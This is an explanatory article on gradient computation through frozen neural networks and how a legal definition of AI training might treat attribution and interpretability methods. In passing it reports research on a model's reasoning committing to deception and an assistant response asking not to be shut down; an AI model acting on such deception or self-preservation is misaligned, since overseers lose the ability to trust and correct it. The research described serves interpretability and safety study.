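# Backward passes that train nothing: gradient computation on frozen models and the legal definition of AI training

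## What a backward pass computes, and when it trains a model

A backward pass calculates how much a neural network's output, or a score computed from it (such as an error score), would change if one of the numbers used in computing that result changed slightly. The calculation starts at the output and works back towards the input, one layer at a time. The resulting rates of change are called gradients.

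Backward passes are best known as part of training, the process in which developers set the numbers stored inside an AI model. The textbook name for the calculation is backpropagation. Strictly, that word refers only to computing gradients, but people often use it for the whole learning procedure, including the step that changes the model.

A researcher can compute the same gradients a developer would use to train a model, but only read them and leave the model unchanged. This can help find out which words in a question influenced the answer, or find an input that makes the model misbehave. Whether this counts as "training" matters little in everyday research, but it matters when governments consider agreements that would limit the training of AI models and leave other computing free, because the drafters have to define training. One simple candidate is "any computation that contains a backward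 pass".

### The forward pass and the loss

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. The input, say a piece of text, first becomes a list of numbers. The bottom layer multiplies those numbers by numbers stored in the model, adds up the products and passes the sums to the layer above, which does the same with its own stored numbers, and so on up to the output. The stored numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. The numbers that travel between layers are activations. (Between the multiplications there are also some fixed functions with no weights in them. They matter a great deal for what a network can do, but not for anything below.)

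A forward pass runs the model from input to output. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the model runs only forward passes. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each forward pass predicts the next token. Engineers call this inference.

To judge an output, someone has to choose a target and a way to score the output's distance from it. This score is called the loss, and a lower loss is better. In basic language model training, the target is the token that actually came next in the text. But a backward pass works for any number computed from the output, such as the probability of a refusal or the gap between the model's scores for two possible answers.

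### A model with two weights

The whole procedure fits into a model with two layers and one weight in each:

h = w1 · x, and then y = w2 · h, so that y = w2 · w1 · x.

With an input of x = 2 and weights w1 = 3 and w2 = 0.5, the forward pass gives h = 6 and y = 3. For a target of 1, the loss ½(y − 1)² is 2.

How would the loss change if one of these numbers moved a little? The answer comes from the chain rule, a piece of school calculus. If a small change in A moves B three times as far, and a small change in B moves C twice as far, then a small change in A moves C six times as far. Rates along a chain multiply. The backward pass applies this from the loss downwards:

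- The gradient for y is y − 1 = 2.
- The gradient for w2 is that 2 times h, because y moves six times as far as w2 does: 2 · 6 = 12.
- The gradient for h is the same 2 times w2: 2 · 0.5 = 1.
- The gradient for w1 is that 1 times x: 1 · 2 = 2.
- The gradient for x is the same 1 times w1: 1 · 3 = 3.

Anyone can check the last figure by hand. Raising x from 2 to 2.001 raises y to 3.0015 and the loss to about 2.003, so the loss rises three times as much as x.

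The backward pass computes all the gradients in one sweep from the output back to the input by reusing intermediate results. In the example, the value 1 at h was used to find the gradients for both w1 and x, and in a deeper network it would also be used for everything before h. One could instead find each gradient by changing each number slightly and running the model again. That is feasible with two weights, but a model with billions of weights would need billions of forward passes.

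### Two results at every layer

In the example, the backward pass computed two numbers at each layer from the layer's error signal, which is the gradient for that layer's output. Multiplying the error signal by the layer's weight gives the activation gradient, which passes down to the layer below. Multiplying the error signal by the layer's input, which the computer stored during the forward pass, gives the weight gradient. The upper layer had an error signal of 2, an activation gradient of 1 and a weight gradient of 12. For the lower layer, these were 1, 3 and 2.

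Real layers have the same structure, with tables of numbers in place of single ones. *OptPipe* (2025), a paper on organising large training runs, gives the algebra for a layer z = Wx, where W is a table of weights and x is a list of inputs. If δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, the gradient for the layer's input (the activation gradient) is Wᵀδ, and the gradient for its weights is δxᵀ. For a layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs, the activation gradient is a list of a thousand numbers, while the weight gradient is a table of a million, one for every weight.

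The backward pass uses each layer's activation gradient to compute all the gradients below it, but no later step uses the layer's weight gradient. A researcher with a frozen model can therefore compute activation gradients all the way down to the input without computing any weight gradients. Computing the weight gradient of a layer near the bottom, however, requires carrying activation gradients through every layer above it. Ordinary training of a whole network so always includes the arithmetic that the researcher performs on the frozen model, and it also computes the weight gradients.

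Training also requires more memory than a backward pass through frozen weights. A layer's weight gradient is computed from the layer's input, so training software has to store that input from the forward pass until the backward pass. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), which describes NVIDIA's software for large training runs, the inputs to layers that multiply by weights take up most of the activation memory. A backward pass through frozen weights doesn't need these inputs, though it still needs some stored values for the fixed functions between the layers.

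### Changing the weights, or changing the input

A positive gradient means that raising the quantity raises the loss. Moving each quantity a small step against its gradient lowers the loss.

We can do this first to the weights. A step of 0.01 times the gradient changes w1 from 3 to 2.98 and w2 from 0.5 to 0.38. The same input x = 2 now gives y ≈ 2.26, and the loss falls from 2 to about 0.8. This is a parameter update, and it has changed the model for every input. The model used to multiply its input by 1.5 and now multiplies it by about 1.13, so an input of 10, which was not used in the update, yields about 11.3 instead of 15. A real training run repeats this cycle many times on different data.

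With the weights frozen at their original values of 3 and 0.5, the gradient for x is 3, and a step of 0.1 times the gradient moves x from 2 to 1.7. (The larger step keeps the figures round.) The output becomes 2.55 and the loss about 1.2. Further steps would bring x towards two-thirds, where the output equals the target of 1 and the loss is zero. However many steps are taken, the model still multiplies its input by 1.5. Someone who had only the model, and no record of the experiment, could not tell that it had taken place.

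Both procedures repeat a forward pass, a backward pass and a small step, and both reduce a loss. They differ in which numbers they change and, less visibly, in what the computer has to calculate. Finding the gradient for x required the values 2, 1 and 3, but not the weight gradients 12 and 2.

### What each part costs

Engineers measure AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication. The standard estimate for a dense model, in which every weight takes part in processing every token, is based on the number of parameters, P. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2P FLOP. Computing the activation gradients uses each weight in the same way and takes another 2P. Computing the weight gradients also takes 2P, because for each weight the computer multiplies an error signal by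 a stored input and adds the product to a running total. Training therefore takes about 6P FLOP per token, or 6PD for a run on D tokens.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, derives these three equal parts from the sizes of the tables involved. EleutherAI's *transformer math* gives the total in the same notation, with 2PD for the forward pass and 4PD for the backward pass, and credits it to scaling studies by OpenAI and DeepMind. Training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

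If the weights stay frozen and the aim is a gradient for the input, the last 2P is unnecessary. The remaining 4P per token is twice the computation of inference and two-thirds that of training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines, reaches the same two-thirds figure for the related case of adapters, small sets of new trainable weights that a developer attaches to a frozen model. For a layer with N inputs and N outputs, each of the three operations takes N² multiply-and-add steps. Freezing the original weights removes one of the three, and the adapter adds only 6NR steps, where R is the adapter's narrow dimension. With N at 4,096 and R at 16, those extra steps are less than one per cent of the full 3N².

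Discussions of monitoring often use the figure that a backward pass takes about twice the FLOP of a forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this ratio as a physical constraint on anyone hiding a training run. The ratio is right for a backward pass that computes both weight and activation gradients. A backward pass that computes only activation gradients takes about the same FLOP as the forward pass.

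The 6P rule is an approximation, and three departures from it are worth knowing:

- Many current models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks. P should then be the number of parameters active per token. For DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, the Megatron Core paper puts this at 37 billion, about an eighteenth of the total.
- The rule leaves out attention, the part of a language model that compares tokens with one another. How To Scale Your Model finds that attention dominates only when the text is more than eight times as long as the model is wide, or about 64,000 tokens for a model of width 8,000.
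- To save memory, engineers often throw away activations during the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass. Doing so for whole layers adds about a third to the cost of training, as one would expect from repeating 2P on top of 6P.

### Running the two halves separately

Engineers who train large models now routinely compute activation gradients and weight gradients separately. They do this for speed, not for legal or safety reasons. For a long time, software offered the backward pass of a layer as a single function, which could make the split look like just a convenient way to write the algebra.

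The reason is pipeline parallelism. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split it into stages, each a block of consecutive layers, and put the stages on different chips. Data move up through the stages in the forward pass, and gradients move back down in the backward pass. Chips sit idle while they wait for their neighbours, and engineers call these gaps bubbles. Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, noticed that some of the waiting was unnecessary. Under the usual arrangement, a stage computed both its activation gradients and its weight gradients before the stage below could start, but the stage below needs only the activation gradients. So they had each stage compute and send those first, and compute the weight gradients later, when the chip would otherwise be idle.

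The tests used models of 1.5 to 28.3 billion parameters and up to 32 GPUs, the chips that run most AI work. Throughput rose by up to 23 per cent over a standard schedule with similar memory use, and by up to 31 per cent with more memory. With identical starting conditions, the loss after every step matched that of the standard schedule to the last bit. Postponing the weight gradients did not change the training because nothing else in the backward pass depends on them.

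The paper also times the forward pass, the activation gradients and the weight gradients separately, which the usual bundled function would not show. The ratio of these times was 10.4 to 10.2 to 7.7 for the largest model and 18.5 to 18.1 to 9.3 for the smallest. The weight gradients thus ran faster than expected from an equal split of FLOP, and the whole backward pass took only about 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as the forward pass.

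Under the formulas of Qi and colleagues, frozen-weight work takes more than two-thirds of the arithmetic of full training when texts are long. Attention compares tokens by multiplying activations by other activations, with no weights involved, so all the backward arithmetic for that step goes into computing activation gradients. Once the text is six times as long as the model is wide, a forward pass plus activation gradients takes five-sixths of the arithmetic of full training.

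Others quickly adopted the idea. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a training run on the scale of leading models that splits the backward computation into one part "for input" and another "for weights". NVIDIA's software has a "Weight-Gradient / Data-Gradient Split", where "data gradient" means the activation gradient. Along with other changes to the schedule, the split helped cut the time chips spent waiting on communication from 30–40 per cent of each training step to under 5 per cent. PyTorch, the most widely used programming toolkit for AI, has separate operations for the two halves. *Training with Zero-Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, by Huang, Constable and colleagues, explains that PyTorch can also divide an ordinary backward pass automatically. A rule that covered only one half would therefore refer to something programmers can identify in their code, at least where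 they have chosen to separate the halves.

### Four events that a rule could name

Four events occur between the start of a backward pass and a finished new model, and a legal definition of training could apply to any of them.

| Event | In the two-weight example | Work that can stop at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Computing activation gradients | 1 for h, 3 for x | Finding which inputs drove an output; searching for inputs |
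| Computing weight gradients | 2 for w1, 12 for w2 | Measuring how sensitive an output is to each weight |
| Updating the parameters | w1 becomes 2.98, w2 becomes 0.38 | A trial change that the researcher then undoes |
| Saving the updated parameters | The new pair goes to disk | Ordinary training |

Whether frozen-weight work produces weight gradients can depend on a programmer's habits. In PyTorch, each set of weights has a setting, `requires_grad`, that controls whether the software computes gradients for it. According to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, this setting is on by default for the weights of a newly built component. A researcher who wants only the gradient for an input, but runs a standard backward pass without turning the setting off, will also compute weight gradients and discard them. A rule about weight gradients could therefore treat two experiments with the same purpose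 and findings differently because of one line of code.

Computing weight gradients and updating the parameters are clearly separate steps. In PyTorch's introductory example, `loss.backward()` computes the gradients and stores them next to the weights without changing the weights. A separate command, `optim.step()`, updates the weights. Large training runs perform many backward passes between updates because the data for a single update do not fit into memory at once. *The Life of a Token* (2026) gives a typical 10⁶ to 10⁷ tokens per update for language models, which the software processes in smaller portions, adding up the gradients as it goes. Most backward passes in an ordinary training run are therefore not directly followed by an update. An inspector who watched a short stretch of such a run might see several backward passes and no change to the model.

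Some software updates the weights as it computes the gradient. *FORGE* (2026) describes a method in which the chip computes a small tile of the weight gradient and immediately applies it to the matching weights. It then writes back to main memory only the new weights and some running averages, computed from the gradients so far, that the next update will need. The complete weight gradient never exists in one place. Computing the gradient and updating the weights are still mathematically distinct, but a rule that relied on observing them separately would not work for this method.

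A model can also be updated without being saved. Before an update, large training runs usually check across all the chips that the gradients are not abnormally large. Waiting for this check leaves chips idle, so Qi and colleagues let each stage update its weights provisionally and finish the check afterwards. If the check fails, the software reverses the update and redoes it correctly, so the model briefly had parameters that no one will ever save or use. A developer could also update a model in memory and put it to work directly from there, with no file on disk, which is a harder case for a rule about saving.

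### The gradient-occurrence test

The gradient-occurrence test treats any computation that contains a backward pass as training, regardless of how the gradients are used. In the two-weight example, changing the weights to 2.98 and 0.38 is training under this test, and so is changing x to 1.7 with the weights frozen. An update test, which treats a computation as training only if it changes the model's parameters, would include the change to the weights but not the change to x.

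Ordinary usage is closer to the update test. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, describe training as an iterative process in which a model learns from data "by adapting the parameters". But their measure of training compute is the total number of operations in that process, including forward passes and the computation of both kinds of gradient. The measure therefore does not use the backward pass to mark where training begins, and it counts the backward pass's operations during training like any others.

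The best-known legal thresholds have this form, and under them it hardly matters whether a single backward pass on a frozen model counts as training, because the pass uses so little compute. US Executive Order 14110, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵. With a 100-billion-parameter model and a 1,000-token prompt, the forward pass and the activation gradients together take about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so reaching the EU threshold would take about 25 billion such experiments.

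Under an agreement that restricts or prohibits training but permits inference, by contrast, the label can decide whether a computation is lawful at all. Rahman and Tajdari cite a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for an international agreement of roughly this kind, with monitoring and limits or bans for training above certain sizes and no restrictions on inference. They point out that it would require a way to tell the two apart on monitored hardware. A backward pass through a frozen model does not clearly belong to either category. It goes beyond what engineers call inference, which consists of forward passes, but it leaves the model unchanged.

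The gradient-occurrence test counts all such work as training. It depends only on whether a gradient was computed, so an official applying it would not have to establish why somebody ran the computation or what happened to the weights afterwards. How much the test would restrict depends heavily on whether it includes a size threshold. Without one, a student who calls `loss.backward()` once on a laptop would legally have trained a model, even if every weight is frozen.

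## Explaining a model by its gradients

Much of the work that the gradient-occurrence test would count as training is attribution, which estimates how much each input, internal component or training example contributed to a model's output. The weights stay frozen. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists gradient inspection among "observation-based" approaches, which change neither a network's architecture nor its parameters.

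Attribution methods differ mainly in whether they compute gradients with respect to the model's input, its internal activations, or its weights. Methods that use weight gradients come closest to training, since they perform every part of a training step except the update.

### Gradients for the input

A saliency map shows how sensitive an output is to each part of the input. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed such maps for a network that sorts photographs into classes by giving each class a score. For a given photograph, they worked back from one class's score to the pixels and used the size of each pixel's gradient to measure its importance.

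A smooth function is approximately linear over a small enough region. Near a particular image I, the score is therefore roughly wᵀI + b, where w is the gradient. The gradient acts like the coefficients of a linear model, and one backward pass computes the whole saliency map. The maps contain information about where objects are, even though the network was trained only on labels and was never shown locations. Boxes based on the maps had an error rate of 46.4 per cent in a 2013 contest for locating objects. The winner, which was trained on locations, had an error rate of 29.9 per cent.

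In a language model, the same calculation runs back to the embedding, the list of numbers that stands for each token.

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, so it can mislead about which inputs mattered. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. This function rises steadily from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. Moving x, the only input, from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero, as if x had no effect. Similarly, once a real classifier gives a class a probability close to 1, small changes to the image hardly change that probability, so even the pixels that raised it have tiny gradients.

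Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a whole path instead of reading one off at the end. The path starts at a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image or, for text, embeddings of all zeros. The attribution for input number i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input. The integral is the average gradient along this line, and the formula multiplies it by the distance this input moved. In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions for all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the actual input and at the baseline.

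The attributions depend on both the baseline and the path. A black pixel compared with a black baseline always scores zero, however much the model relies on it, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. Other paths give attributions that add up to the same total, and *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) proposes one. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always gives equal credit to two inputs with identical roles and values.

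In practice the integral becomes a sum over 20 to 300 points, and each point needs a forward and a backward pass. With frozen weights, the two passes take about the same amount of computation, so the whole calculation takes 40 to 600 times as much as running the model once. Methods that don't use gradients can take far more. One such method, from economics, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

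It is hard to check whether any of these maps is right. Sundararajan and colleagues looked for an empirical test but could think of none that distinguished a bad explanation from odd behavior by the model, so they argued from axioms instead.

### Swapping activations inside the model

Activation patching is a more direct test of a model's internal components. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, copies a single activation from one run into the other, lets the later layers recompute, and measures how much the output changes.

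Nanda's *Attribution Patching* illustrates this with a task that has become a standard test case. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should complete with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the right answer is "John". The measure is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". If copying one component's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run changes the answer back to "Mary", that component probably carries the information about who gave the bag. The component might be an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a single neuron.

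Each swap needs its own forward pass, which becomes expensive with many components. Attribution patching replaces all the swaps with one estimate:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The gradient here is that of the score difference with respect to the activation, taken in the corrupted run. (Where an activation is a list of numbers, the researcher multiplies entry by entry and adds the products.) The calculation takes a forward pass on each of the two prompts and one backward pass on the corrupted one. The backward pass produces the activation gradients for every layer, so these three passes are enough to score all the components at once. Nanda stresses that the gradients are for activations and not, as is usual, for parameters.

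The two-weight model from the previous section, y = w2 · w1 · x with weights of 3 and 0.5, shows when the shortcut works. Changing the input from 2 (clean) to 1 (corrupted) lowers h from 6 to 3 and y from 3 to 1.5. Copying h = 6 into the corrupted run therefore raises y by 1.5. The estimate is (6 − 3) × 0.5 = 1.5, which is exactly right because y is linear in h. If the measure is instead the loss ½(y − 1)², the same swap raises it by 1.875, from 0.125 to 2. But the gradient for h in the corrupted run is only 0.25, so the estimate is 0.75, less than half the true effect. The estimate is too low because the loss gets steeper as h rises from 3 to 6, and the gradient is taken only at h = 3.

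### The cost of doing without gradients

For a model with 70 billion parameters and a prompt of 1,000 tokens, one forward pass takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and computing the activation gradients takes about the same amount. Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass, so it takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP regardless of how many components the researcher scores. Activation patching uses a forward pass for each component, so scoring a million components takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than 300,000 times as much.

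Nanda estimates that attribution patching takes as much computation as four forward passes instead of three, which would be right if the software also computed weight gradients. Activation patching can also be made somewhat more efficient. A swap does not affect the layers below it or the tokens before it, so a careful programmer could reuse those results. If the components are spread evenly through the model and the prompt, this might save three-quarters of the work, but activation patching would still take about 80,000 times as much computation as attribution patching.

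In *AtP*, a Google DeepMind study, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion components in the company's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token as a separate component. Swapping them one by one would take about 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. By the usual 6PD rule, training Chinchilla on its 1.4 trillion tokens took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so an exhaustive study of one prompt would need about two-thirds as much computation as training the model.

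Two other methods also search without gradients. The first swaps random subsets of components many times and compares the average effect with and without a given component. The second swaps whole blocks and looks inside only those that matter. Kramár and colleagues tested both on models of up to 12 billion parameters. Both needed less computation than swapping components one at a time, but attribution patching outperformed both.

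A strict gradient-occurrence test would therefore permit 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP of activation patching, which contains no backward pass, but would classify 4.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP spent estimating the same quantities with gradients as training. Using patching alone, researchers could still study the same questions, but mostly in small models or coarse components.

### How good the estimates are

How much such a rule would cost researchers depends partly on whether the gradient estimates are any good. Nanda found them decent for small activations, such as the output of one attention head, and bad for large ones. The worst cases in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, were the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and the first MLP layer. (MLP layers are the blocks of neurons that process each token separately.)

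Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses components that matter. The first is another case of the flat-function problem, in which a head's attention is already at an extreme where small changes have no effect, so the gradient is close to zero. The second occurs when a component affects the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects nearly cancel. A small error in either effect can then make the estimate far too small. Kramár and colleagues address the first problem by recomputing the attention step exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. For the second, they repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer. Both changes reduced the number of missed components, though the second requires noticeably more computation.

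Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, changed the backward pass with a method called relevance patching, which treats some parts of the network as constants, including the factors that rescale activations between layers. It needs the same three passes as attribution patching. The researchers compared both methods with real swaps on 100 prompt pairs of the John-and-Mary kind in eight models. For the MLP layers of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching, no better than guessing, and 0.956 for relevance patching. For attention outputs the two were often close, at 0.979 and 0.962 in GPT-2 Small. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, attribution patching scored between 0.23 and 0.47 and relevance patching between 0.55 and 0.62, so the estimates improved but were still unreliable.

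Relevance patching runs an ordinary backward pass through an edited version of the model's calculation, so the numbers it produces are deliberately not the model's true gradients. This also creates a small problem of definition, because a rule about "backward passes" could cover the method while a rule about "gradients" did not.

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the most thorough diagnosis so far. It writes the error of the estimate as ½δᵀHδ plus a remainder, where δ is the change in the activation and H is the table of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves. Earlier corrections focused on the component itself or the step straight after it. Zhang and Wang measured the curvature of the whole network and found it 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component, with almost no correlation between the two. A correction based on local curvature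 made the estimate much worse, with errors above 750 per cent. Most of the error arises further downstream, as in the two-weight example, where the curvature comes from the loss and not from h.

Their correction adds the missing term. The software computes the gradient, then differentiates it in the direction of the swap, which amounts to a backward pass through a backward pass. In the two-weight example, the second derivative of the loss for h is 0.25, so the extra term is ½ × 3² × 0.25 = 1.125. Adding this to the first estimate of 0.75 gives 1.875, the true effect. In real networks, which are more complex, a single correction can overshoot, but the researcher can then split the swap into smaller steps and correct each one.

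The table covers five of the fourteen combinations of model and task. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The "names" task is the John-and-Mary one, and "facts" tests recall of simple facts.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction step | Five correction steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
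| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

Across all fourteen cases, the error of plain attribution patching ranged from 7 to 69 per cent. The correction works very well for names in most models but does little for facts, where the errors remain around half the range. This may be partly because the corrupted prompt in the facts task contains a random word, a cruder change than swapping two names. The correction also loses some of the method's main advantage because it needs a separate calculation for each component.

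In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) tried a different repair, which combines gradients with a few real swaps. They noticed that on any one prompt, the errors for many neurons were often in the same direction. So they made real swaps for a small, representative sample of neurons and shifted all the unchecked estimates by the sample's median error. They used the rest of their 256 swaps per layer to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 per cent, compared with using the same running time only to check the largest estimates. On a 32-billion-parameter model the reduction was 14 to 18 per cent.

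The correction has to come from a representative sample of neurons. The error rose in eight of nine settings when Zhang and colleagues took the correction from the neurons with the largest estimates. When they reused corrections from earlier prompts on later ones, the error in a component's average effect fell by 75 to 79 per cent for facts but rose by 52 per cent for names in one of the two models.

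Nearly all of these tests run language models on short, tidy prompts. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimates with real swaps in two models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one, π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, too small to distinguish from chance. When the researchers changed a direction in the instruction, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect of any change they tried, but the real effect was negative.

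For many purposes, rough estimates are good enough. Nanda recommends attribution patching for finding candidates, which a researcher then tests by actually swapping activations. A false alarm takes one extra forward pass to rule out, but a component that the estimates miss may never be tested. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a large scale in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used gradients to score every MLP neuron in six models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks, and took the top 0.1 per cent for each task. Then they replaced those neurons' activations with activations from a different version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 per cent on other tasks of the same broad type, such as social reasoning, and by 2.5 per cent on tasks of other types.

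Safety researchers use the method too. *The Point of No Return* (2026) looks for the place in a model's written reasoning where the model commits to deceiving someone. The study applies attribution patching to a deceptive and an honest continuation of the same text to find the attention heads involved.

### From components to circuits

A list of important components does not show how they work together, so researchers look for a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for a particular behaviour. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, counts more than 79,000 connections in a model with only 2 billion parameters, and finding the exact best subset of them is computationally intractable.

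*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, by Syed, Rager and Conmy, extended the gradient estimate to connections between components. The score for a connection is the change in the earlier component's output multiplied by the gradient at the later component's input. Two forward passes and one backward pass are again enough to score every connection, and the researcher then removes the weakest ones. In their tests, this method was better at finding circuits than existing methods, which relied on real swaps.

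A later version, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, handles flat regions the way integrated gradients does for inputs. It averages the gradient over several points on a straight line between the corrupted and the clean input, so it needs several backward passes.

The results depend heavily on the method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ran integrated gradients and relevance patching on five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, with 1,000 examples per task. The two methods' scores for the same components had an average correlation of only 0.36. Their circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical circuits. The circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56.

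Li and Subramani also compared coarse circuits of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits of single neurons. The coarse circuits were hardly specific to their tasks. With integrated gradients, switching off a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. Neuron circuits were much more specific, though they varied a lot between examples.

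Without gradients, researchers could still swap each of the models' coarse components directly, since each model had only between 234 and 1,188 of them. But the models had roughly 230,000 to 350,000 neurons, and swapping each neuron on 1,000 examples would take hundreds of millions of forward passes for every task. The coarse-component analysis, which remains practical without gradients, is the least informative about a particular task.

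Another drawback of single neurons is that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, published by Anthropic, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace neurons with units that are easier to interpret. They first train a separate tool to imitate the model's MLP layers using a large set of features, few of which are active at any one time. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable idea, such as Texas. For a given prompt, they then build a version of the model in which features stand in for the neurons, with an added error term so that the output still matches. They hold the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This makes each feature's effect on the next linear, so a gradient gives the exact strength of the connection. The software runs a backward pass from each feature of interest, then removes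 the weak connections to produce what they call an attribution graph.

One of their graphs shows Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, completing a sentence about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which lead to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

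The gradients are exact only for the substitute model, which may work differently from the original, and holding attention constant leaves out how the model computed its attention patterns. Lindsey and colleagues reported in a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Claude's weights stay frozen throughout, but building the tool is training in the ordinary sense, and an update test would have to account for that as well.

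### Tracing an output back to the training data

Training-data attribution estimates which training examples made a model respond as it did. The direct test is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the responses. Doing this for every document in a large corpus would take too much compute, so researchers use weight gradients instead.

In the two-weight model, the training example x = 2 with a target of 1 gave weight gradients of 2 for w1 and 12 for w2. These gradients can be used to predict how training on that example would affect the model's loss on another case, x = 1, also with a target of 1. The loss there is 0.125, and the weight gradients are 0.25 and 1.5. Multiplying the matching gradients and adding the products gives 2 × 0.25 + 12 × 1.5 = 18.5. This predicts that a training step of 0.001 times the gradient on the first example would lower the loss on the second by about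 0.0185. Taking the step lowers it by about 0.0178, which is close to the prediction. Computing the prediction does not require changing any weights.

Influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017) brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, refine this calculation. They estimate what would happen if the example had counted for slightly more during the whole of training, after which the other examples would have pulled the weights to a new balance. The estimate is

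∇L(query)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(example)

where each ∇L is a list of weight gradients and H is the table of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the weights. A positive value means that the example lowers the loss on the query. For a model with a billion weights, H would have 10¹⁸ entries, so any practical method has to approximate it.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used gradients to estimate which training texts most influenced a model's responses, for models of up to 52 billion parameters. In one response they studied, an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. The most influential texts for a small model mainly shared phrases with the response, while those for the largest model shared its themes, such as a wish to survive. Such evidence could help show whether a worrying answer repeats a particular text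 or draws on something more general.

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) describes TrackStar, a Google method for searching a complete training corpus. TrackStar compresses each example's weight gradients into a much shorter list of numbers, adjusts for the optimizer's running averages and the curvature of the loss, and scales all the lists to the same magnitude. The researchers used it to search more than 160 billion tokens for texts that had influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar did best at finding texts that changed the model's predictions, but an ordinary keyword search did better at finding texts that stated the fact in question. A researcher who only wants to know where a fact appears may therefore not need gradients. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for data attribution in language models,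 found that no method was best at every task.

Training-data attribution computes weight gradients, often on the same documents the model was trained on, but does not update the weights. Doing this for a whole corpus can take about as much compute as training on it. A rule that defined training by weight gradients would include attribution, as would the gradient-occurrence test, but an update test would not.

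Even a rule about weight gradients would have to specify whether it covers compressed ones. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that saves memory and time by compressing the two factors of a layer's weight gradient, the layer's error signal and its input, before multiplying them. The software obtains a small summary of the weight gradient without ever computing the full gradient.

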